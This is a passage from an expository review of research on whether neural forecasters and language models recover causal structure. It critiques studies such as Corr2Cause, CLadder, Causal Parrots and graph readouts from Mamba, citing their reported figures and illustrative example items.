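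The transformers achieved this by learning which tokens were more probable than others, not by matching the exact probabilities. A model might correctly rank rain above snow whether or not the barometer has fallen, yet give rain a slightly different probability in each case when the two should be equal. A readout like TRACE could then produce a false arrow from that difference.

For text, it can also be unclear whether the graph describes the sentence or the events it reports. In "people opened their umbrellas because it was raining", the umbrellas come before the rain, so a token-level graph could contain an arrow from "umbrellas" to "raining". That arrow might correctly describe how the sentence unfolds, but it reverses the real cause and effect. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (2026) likewise uses "causal structure" to mean which earlier elements of a sequence a later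 one depends on.

### A readout that failed its controls

In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) began with a promising result of their own. They had trained Mamba, a *state-space model*, to forecast several time series at once. A state-space model is a network that carries a running summary of the sequence from step to step. One table of weights, W_in, feeds the series into the network, and another, W_out, turns the network's internal numbers into forecasts. The absolute value of the product W_out W_in gives a score for every possible arrow in the causal graph, and high scores seemed to pick out the true arrows.

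Accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that a true arrow scores higher than a false one, so 0.5 is chance. Replacing Mamba with a purely linear network left accuracy unchanged or improved it on all six simulated datasets. On a chaotic system with three variables, the linear network scored 0.94 and Mamba 0.52. The readout seems to have worked only to the extent that it reproduced a linear regression of each variable on the previous time step.

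They then compared a version of the network that used several past steps with carefully tuned linear regressions. The network recovered the graph better in only 6 of 48 comparisons and never forecast better. The strongest of these regressions was usually *Lasso*, which uses a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero.

The clearest comparison used Lorenz-96, a set of equations that imitates the weather. Its true graph is known because it is a simulation.

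| Method | AUROC on Lorenz-96 |
|---|---|
| PCMCI (independence tests for time series) | 0.986 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.983 |
| Granger test on pairs of variables | 0.979 |
| Tuned Lasso | 0.974 |
| Network using several past steps | 0.916 |
| Mamba readout | 0.722 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.669 |

PCMCI+, a variant that also looks for effects within a time step, did worse than Mamba, so not every established method did well.

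On real climate data, the ranking of the six methods depended on which arrows counted as true. The first list included arrows between two indices that measure the same Pacific climate pattern with opposite signs. The Granger test ranked first on that list, but when those arrows were removed, it fell to last and Mamba ranked first. Only three true arrows remained, so Lade and colleagues advise against reading much into either ranking.

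Their most striking early finding was that interventional data helped the network more than it helped Lasso in all 12 settings they tried. But adding this data also made the dataset larger. When they gave the comparison group the same number of extra observations, they found that about 60% of the advantage came from the amount of data. Repeating the experiment earlier with 20 random seeds had not revealed this, because repetition makes the result of an unfair comparison more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

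The rest of the advantage depended on an unusual kind of intervention, which overwrote a variable with a new random number at every step. With the standard intervention, which holds the variable at a constant value, the advantage averaged only 0.002 and was statistically significant in 3 of the 12 settings. Random overwriting also improved the ordinary Granger test. With 30 variables, the test's AUROC rose by 0.095, more than the network's did.

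Lasso did badly because it tried to predict variables even while someone was overwriting them. During that time, a variable's causes don't affect it, so the regression is fitting noise. ENCO avoids this by leaving out those predictions. The network seemed good at learning from interventions mostly because it was resistant to this noise.

The network still had some advantages over regression. In one setting with 20 variables, 300 time steps and mildly non-linear relations, it beat the best regression in 87% of comparisons, by 0.12 on average. Both failed when the relations were more strongly non-linear, and Lasso was better when they were linear. The network also gained about 0.07 more than Lasso from extra observations when there were 20 or 30 variables. Its resistance to corrupted data is useful too, but Lade and colleagues don't count it as causal discovery.

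These controls refute only one way of reading a graph out of a forecaster, the product of W_out and W_in. That product leaves out everything between the first and last layers, where a deep network does most of its computation. Lade and colleagues also applied it to a transformer, but they didn't test slopes, attention weights or TRACE. Wang and colleagues had already compared their method with PCMCI, DYNOTEARS and Granger tests, but Math and Lienhart had not done so with theirs, because they consider such methods unsuitable for single sequences with thousands of event types. They could still run a simpler check on a few event types by estimating the probabilities from counts in the training sequences instead of from a network.

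### The predictive-causal gap

Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, argues that training on prediction can lead a network *away* from causal structure. The argument divides the world into a system s, which the modeller cares about, and an environment e. In the main example, each variable depends on values from the previous step:

s := 0.05s − 0.90e + noise with variance 0.05

e := 0.98e + noise with variance 0.10

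An *encoder* compresses s and e into one number, y = w₁s + w₂e, with w₁² + w₂² = 1. Training finds the weights that let y predict its own next value with the smallest squared error. Liu counts the encoder as causal if y = s, and proves that for some systems the best encoder isn't causal. Such systems are not rare, and allowing more complex encoders can't make y = s the best choice.

Liu also trained 2,695 small networks as encoders and measured their *causal fidelity*, the share of the encoder's sensitivity that goes to s. The average was 0.49, and only 2.5% of the networks scored above 0.70. In a separate experiment, recurrent networks learned to forecast a simulated oscillator and the environment that drives it. After the environment changed, their median error was 1.82 times as large as before, compared with 1.00 times for networks that forecast only the oscillator.

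The main difficulty is the definition of "causal". In Liu's equations, e is a direct cause of s, and a much stronger one than the previous value of s, so an encoder that ignored e would leave out the main cause. The true mechanism for s would have a causal fidelity of only 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 0.05. Liu also calculates that, when the task is to predict the next value of s, encoding almost nothing but e reduces the error from 0.174 to 0.050. Causal fidelity therefore measures whether a network concentrates on the variables the modeller cares about, which is a reasonable goal but not the same as recovering causes.

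The training objective is also a poor measure of how well an encoder predicts y. The error can be small because y is easy to predict or because y hardly varies. The last column follows from Liu's equations.

| Encoder | Variance of y | Prediction error | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| System only | 2.31 | 0.174 | 92% |
| Environment only | 2.53 | 0.100 | 96% |
| Liu's best encoder (0.72s + 0.69e) | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.2% |

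The best encoder wins because s and e nearly cancel out, leaving a number that barely changes and is almost impossible to predict. The small networks may also have given nearly the same output for every input, which would be consistent with their error being 99.3% lower than the best linear encoder's. In that case, an average fidelity close to 0.5 would mean only that their outputs favored neither variable.

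The increase in error also has a simple explanation. The change in the environment doubled the standard deviation of its noise from 0.2 to 0.4, while the oscillator's stayed at 0.3. A perfect forecaster's squared error would grow by a factor of (0.3² + 0.4²)/(0.3² + 0.2²), or 1.92, if it predicted both variables, and wouldn't grow if it predicted only the oscillator. If Liu's error for the first group covers both variables, as the set-up suggests, the ratios of 1.82 and 1.00 are close to those of perfect forecasters. Comparing the two groups' errors on the oscillator alone would test whether one had learned a more fragile representation.

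### What a convincing test needs

The storm example suggests a fairer test of whether a forecaster contains a causal graph:

1. Simulate many variables, including pressure, barometer and storms, and take the true arrows from the equations. Check that clues such as varsortability don't reveal the graph.
2. Train one forecaster with the pressure in its data and another without it, and see whether the readout draws an arrow from the barometer to the storms.
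3. Give the same data to a linear regression, a Granger test and PCMCI.
4. Hold the barometer needle still in the simulator, and check whether the graph correctly predicts that the storms won't change.

If the forecaster trains on interventions, the comparison group needs the same number of extra observations, and the researchers should decide in advance what counts as an intervention. To show that the network also *uses* the graph, they would have to edit its activations, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte did.

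The hidden pressure is the hardest part, because a forecaster without pressure data has to use the barometer to predict correctly. A readout can at best mark the arrow as doubtful. Rohekar and colleagues' method can do this in principle, but they haven't compared its graphs with known ones. Wang and colleagues hid variables and compared the results with true graphs, but they needed a separate algorithm to correct the false arrows.

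## Causal judgements of language models and the wording of their training text

A readout looks inside a network, but most people who want a causal judgement from a language model simply ask for one. A correct answer can come from at least three different abilities:

- *Recalling* a causal fact that the training text states: "Does smoking cause lung cancer?"
- *Inferring* a cause from described statistics: "A and B are unrelated, but both correlate with C, and no other variable is involved. Does A cause C?"
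- *Reasoning* from a given causal graph: "Glims cause torps, and nothing else links the two. If someone removes all the torps, will there be fewer glims?"

A person could answer the question about smoking from memory, without understanding causation. The Tübingen collection of real cause-effect pairs, used to test causal inference, can easily become a test of memory too, because a language model can name the cause from the labels "age" and "hourly wage" without any data. The model's training data may also include the collection. When Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 part of the collection's data table in 2023, the model reproduced 61% of the rest.

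### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues argue in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that language models recite causal knowledge but have none of their own. In their example, a researcher can work out that altitude affects temperature by measuring both at many weather stations, whereas a language model can read that conclusion in Wikipedia. The model then learns which causal statements people make, just as it learns which words go together.

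They formalise this with a *meta* causal model, a structural causal model in which a variable describes another causal model. For example, the variable's value could be a graph in which a country's wealth affects both its chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, with no arrow between those two. Anyone who reads that graph can conclude that eating more chocolate would not produce more laureates. This inference doesn't contradict the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the observed text already contains the causal assumptions. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data and reciting it reduced the training error.

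They acknowledge that proving the conjecture would be extremely difficult, so they tested how well models answer causal questions. Twenty of the questions were about chains, such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, although saying "yes" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, but an earlier version of the paper may have been in its training data.

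Another 15 questions used everyday phrases and invented words such as "Quab" and "Wahrg". GPT-4 got 13 right, including all six that used only invented words. These six count against the strict form of the conjecture, since ordinary text doesn't state what Quabs cause. Even if the text states the general rule about chains, applying it to new names is already a simple kind of reasoning.

The main reply to the parrot argument is that text recording causal facts is a legitimate source of causal knowledge. Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer also read it or heard it from someone. Zečević and colleagues themselves say that a model counts as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, whatever the answer's source. The replies to Pearl's argument also support this view, since text can report interventions.

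I find the reply convincing about where the knowledge comes from, but it leaves two practical worries. Text also contains false causal statements, and a model that only repeats its training text cannot identify a cause that nobody has written down.

### Words that make a difference

*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) gives a philosophical account of how language models could learn causal structure from text. It relies on the *method of difference*, which John Stuart Mill made famous. If two cases differ in only one circumstance, and a phenomenon occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is relevant to the phenomenon. People use this method to find out which switch controls which light in an unfamiliar room.

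For a language model, the circumstances are the earlier tokens and the phenomenon is the next one. In "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", both "dog" and "German" make a difference to "Hund". By training on many varied sentences, the network learns which words matter in which contexts and stores this in its weights. Pietsch points out that developers look for varied text and delete repeated sentences, which would make little sense if models learned mainly by counting repetitions. He concludes that models learn causal and definitional structure in text, and that this structure matches the world if the training text is well chosen.

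The account fits next-token prediction well, but inferring causes in the world from text requires much more. In the street diary, the word "umbrellas" greatly changes the probability of "rain", although umbrellas don't cause rain. The method of difference also requires that no other relevant circumstance varies. Someone testing light switches can ensure this by flipping one at a time. But a writer chooses all the words of a sentence together, often because of the same event, so two naturally occurring sentences rarely differ in just one relevant respect.

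### Order of mention

Researchers can test what models learn from the wording of their training text by changing it. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, invented a causal graph of 100 events with names like "event12". They generated 40,000 short passages about when and where the events happened, or what would have happened without them, and trained Llama 2 further on most of them. The passages didn't state which events caused which, so the model could not answer causal questions from memory.

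In one experiment, every passage mentioned the earlier event first ("X preceded Y"), and in another, second ("Y followed X"), although the two wordings mean the same thing. The table shows how often the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, then favoured the conclusion that X caused Y. Random guessing would give 33%.

| Training sentences | Test wording "X causes Y" | Test wording "Y is caused by X" |
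|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 93% | 2% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model had learned which event name comes first in a sentence and did not use the sentence's meaning. A model ten times the size did the same. The test may exaggerate the effect because it measured the probability of the last event name given the rest of the sentence, and that probability depends heavily on word order.

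Using the less common order in just 10% of the passages greatly reduced the problem. With the order fully mixed, the 7-billion-parameter model drew these conclusions:

| Training statement | Correct conclusion | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | 77% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither caused the other | 85% | 33% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | 29% | 33% |
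| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | 54% | 50% |

The result for time order is less impressive than it looks, because a model that commits the *post hoc* fallacy will also correctly answer that the later event did not cause the earlier one. Joshi and colleagues found that the models did tend to commit this fallacy, inferring that the earlier event *caused* the later one, and that larger models did so more often.

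The counterfactual statements are the most informative because they come closest to an explicit claim that X caused Y. Even the largest model did no better than guessing on the positive ones. Joshi and colleagues conclude that language models may not infer much causal knowledge beyond what their training text states. That conclusion is fair for Llama 2 and these short additional training runs. Models that write out their reasoning might still draw the inference when both statements are in the prompt, but this experiment didn't test that.

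### How often the text states a cause

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, studied causal statements from the ordinary training of OLMo and BLOOM, two language models whose training text can be searched. OLMo's training text contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across the relations they checked, correct statements were on average about 12 times as common as incorrect ones.

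Researchers grouped causal relations by how often the training text stated them and compared the language model OLMo's average accuracy across the groups. When OLMo had to identify the direction of causation, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.87 for one collection of relations and 0.95 for another. These correlations use group averages, so accuracy on individual relations could vary much more. Frequent relations may also be easier for other reasons, such as involving familiar words.

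A second experiment addressed this objection by controlling how often causal relations appeared in the training text. Feng and colleagues made up 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted statements of these relations into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times and trained OLMo on the documents. Accuracy rose with each increase. When they kept 1,000 correct statements and added reversed ones, the model's confidence in the correct direction generally fell.

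This is good evidence that repetition itself affects causal judgements. That seems to conflict with Pietsch's emphasis on variety, but the inserted statements used several wordings and appeared among different sentences, so variety probably increased with the number of repetitions. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that models given a passage to read generally identify causal relations better when it uses explicit causal words.

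But the models' answers also changed with context, so they were not simply repeating fixed sentences. A causal relation can hold in one context and not in another. Rain, for example, may cause flooding in a city with poor drainage but not in one with good drainage. In one set of questions, GPT-4o answered "yes" to 69% of causal relations without context, 92% with a context that made the relation more plausible, and 27% with one that made it less plausible.

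### Corr2Cause

The second ability, inferring causes from described statistics, has its own benchmark. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, introduced Corr2Cause, a set of about 208,000 items generated from causal graphs with two to six variables. The variables have letters for names, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. A typical small item would be:

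*Premise:* In a closed system of three variables, A correlates with C, and B correlates with C. However, A is independent of B.

*Hypothesis:* A directly causes C.

Since A and B are independent, there is no arrow between them, so each must have its own link to C. If C caused either of them, A and B would be correlated through C. The only remaining graph is A → C ← B, so the hypothesis is valid.

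If A and B instead correlate but are independent given C, two chains and a fork fit equally well, as with clouds, rain and umbrellas. A directly causes C in only one of these three graphs. Corr2Cause counts a hypothesis as valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the premise, so the hypothesis that A directly causes C is invalid.

More than four fifths of the items are invalid, so a model can score well on accuracy by calling every item invalid. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score for valid items. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 29, compared with 20 for random guessing, and the best of 17 models scored 33. Fine-tuning raised the best score to 95, but this fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the hypotheses and to 68 when they renamed the variables from A, B and C to Z, Y and X. Neither change affects the logic, so the model had learned a shortcut that depended on the wording.

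The same experiment also allows a comparison of two network designs. An *encoder* such as BERT processes each token using the tokens before and after it, while a *decoder-only* model such as GPT uses only those before it. An encoder might have an advantage here because it can interpret the premise in light of the hypothesis that follows. The table shows the fine-tuned models' average F1 scores.

| Fine-tuned models | Original items | Reworded | Renamed variables |
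|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decoder-only models | 87 | 60 | 43 |
| Four BERT encoders | 84 | 64 | 39 |
| Four RoBERTa encoders | 91 | 61 | 61 |

Only the RoBERTa models handled new variable names noticeably better. RoBERTa has essentially the same design as BERT but was trained longer on more text, so reading in both directions can't fully explain the improvement. Every group lost at least 19 points on reworded items.

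### Newer models on Corr2Cause

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) tested two models that reason at length before answering. GLM-5.1 scored 34 and Qwen3-30B scored 33, barely above GPT-4's score three years earlier.

These numbers warrant caution. GLM-5.1's accuracy was 37.5%, far below the score a model would get by calling every hypothesis invalid, so it must have called many invalid hypotheses valid, which is odd for a model that can work through the cases step by step. The paper also gives the test set size as 7,524, but that is the number of five-variable *training* items in Jin and colleagues' dataset, whose test set has 1,162 items. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, so the scores don't show what the best current models can do.

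Roy and Parbhoo also offer a theorem to explain such failures. It assumes that:

1. The model scores each possible answer by a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. Training can change the weights but not the features.
2. The overall size of the weights is at most B, however many variables the item has.
3. The features of the right answer and those of a wrong one form two lists of numbers, each of length κ in the geometric sense, with a cosine similarity of at least 1 − δ.

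Under these assumptions, the two scores can differ by at most

Bκ√(2δ)

If B and κ are both 1, the gap is at most 0.2 when the similarity is 98%, and at most 0.02 when it is 99.98%. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks with the square of the number of variables, because the texts get longer while the part that differs stays short. Going from 6 variables to 24 would then cut the maximum gap to a quarter.

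The theorem supports much less than their conclusion that fine-tuning and prompting face a fundamental barrier. A small gap in the right direction still gives the right answer. Real training usually changes a network's features, and a model that reasons in writing can turn a small difference in the question into a large one in the text it writes. The theorem also doesn't depend on causation. It applies equally to deciding whether a 500-digit number is even, since changing the last digit can reverse the answer while the rest of the text stays the same.

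It also doesn't limit what passive data can teach, because none of its assumptions concerns data collection. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's transformer, for example, learned to answer counterfactual questions from passive text. Roy and Parbhoo are also wrong to say, in their main illustration, that a chain and a fork are not Markov equivalent and require opposite labels. The two are equivalent, and Corr2Cause gives a hypothesis the same label whenever the premise is the same.

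In their proposed remedy, a language model suggests several graphs and then answers simple questions, such as whether one variable would change if someone set another. A separate program updates the probability of each graph after every answer. With this method, GLM-5.1's score rose from 34 to 93. Nobody actually intervenes on a variable, and the model answers from the same premise as before, so the method can only help it use that information better.

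They also created a version with up to 24 variables, on which the method reached at most 86% accuracy. Every hypothesis in that version is invalid, so always answering "invalid" would score 100%.

### CLadder

CLadder, which Jin released with other colleagues in 2023, tests reasoning from a given graph. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes how it was built. Each item combines a causal graph of yes-or-no variables with a question. A program computes the answer, and a template turns everything into ordinary language.

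An item of this kind might describe a treatment. Half of the patients have a severe illness, and doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The table gives the chance of recovery.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Severe illness | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| All patients | 0.54 | 0.75 |

If severity affects both treatment and recovery in the graph, we have to compare patients of equal severity to tell whether the treatment increases the chance of recovery. It does, because treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70, and treating no one would give 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55.

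But suppose that, in the graph, the treatment affects severity, for example through side effects. The difference in severity is then part of the treatment's effect, so the right comparison is between 0.54 and 0.75, and the answer is no. The numbers are the same in both cases, so only the graph determines which comparison is right.

*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) reports that the CLadder benchmark was challenging for language models. The earliest models scored only slightly above chance. By 2026, reasoning models regularly exceeded 90%, according to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026). The study used 9,866 newly generated items, so the models could not have memorised the exact questions.

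However, the items contain strong surface cues. A model can answer many questions about average effects by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". If the treatment item listed the mild cases first, a model using this rule would compare 0.80 with 0.90 and correctly answer "yes" for the first graph. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest on simple text features, and it answered 87% of the items correctly.

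They also fine-tuned four language models that had probably never seen CLadder and had scored between 52% and 64%. After 2,000 examples all four exceeded 80%, and after 16,000 all exceeded 94%. The models improved at about the same rate even though the largest had roughly ten times as many parameters as the smallest, which suggests they were learning something simple.

Finally, they deleted the description of the graph and the background conditions from the items. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models learned CLadder's patterns from copies of it in their training text. They also report that models with high accuracy on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with similar questions.

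The deletion experiment shows that a high score on CLadder is poor evidence of reasoning from a graph. It is weaker evidence about what the models do when the graph is there, because a capable reader could often guess the missing graph from the variable names or from which probabilities the item lists. Nobody outside the companies can check whether CLadder was in the training text, so some of the improvement since 2023 may be real.

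### Conflicting evidence in a prompt

A model may also have to choose between two kinds of evidence. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) trained small transformers on synthetic systems and tested them on 50 systems in which raising X raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes X and Y negatively correlated. Each prompt contained four records, and the model had to predict what Y would be if someone set X to a given value.

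| Records in training and test prompts | Right direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The result in the first row is unsurprising, given the hidden common cause. Training on a larger share of interventional questions didn't help on these prompts either. The predicted effects became larger but were usually still in the wrong direction.

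The mixed prompts are more informative because they include evidence for the correct causal direction. When the observations were removed from these prompts, the same network identified the direction correctly in 7 of 9 systems without retraining. When the observations were kept and the number of interventions was doubled, it was correct in only 4 of 8. These samples are small, but they suggest that the network had learned to use interventional evidence and that the observations interfered with that use. A network with 0.93 billion parameters, still small by current standards, showed a similar difference.

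### Separating inference from recall and surface cues

Invented names are the usual safeguard against recall, and they work, but they don't remove surface cues. CLadder replaced ordinary nouns with nonsense words and found almost no change in accuracy, but we would also expect this from a model that compares the first two probabilities. New items from a public generator have the same weakness, because they keep the generator's patterns.

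| Design | Prevents recall of the answer | Controls for surface cues |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known causes with real names | No | No |
| Invented names | Yes | No |
| New items from a public generator | Yes, for exact items | No |
| Rewording and renaming after fine-tuning | Yes, for exact wording | Partly |
| Training text that the researchers wrote | Yes | Only if they also vary the wording |
| Paired items in which only the graph differs | Yes, with invented names | Yes, for cues outside the graph |

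The two versions of the treatment item are such a pair. A model that doesn't use the graph gives both the same answer, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50%, however well it has learned other patterns in the generator's output. The researchers would also need to vary how they describe the graph, or a model could learn to match particular phrases with "yes" and "no".

Fixed questions can't show whether a model knows what evidence to look for, so *ACED-Bench* (2026) evaluates how language-model agents acquire causal evidence and act on it.
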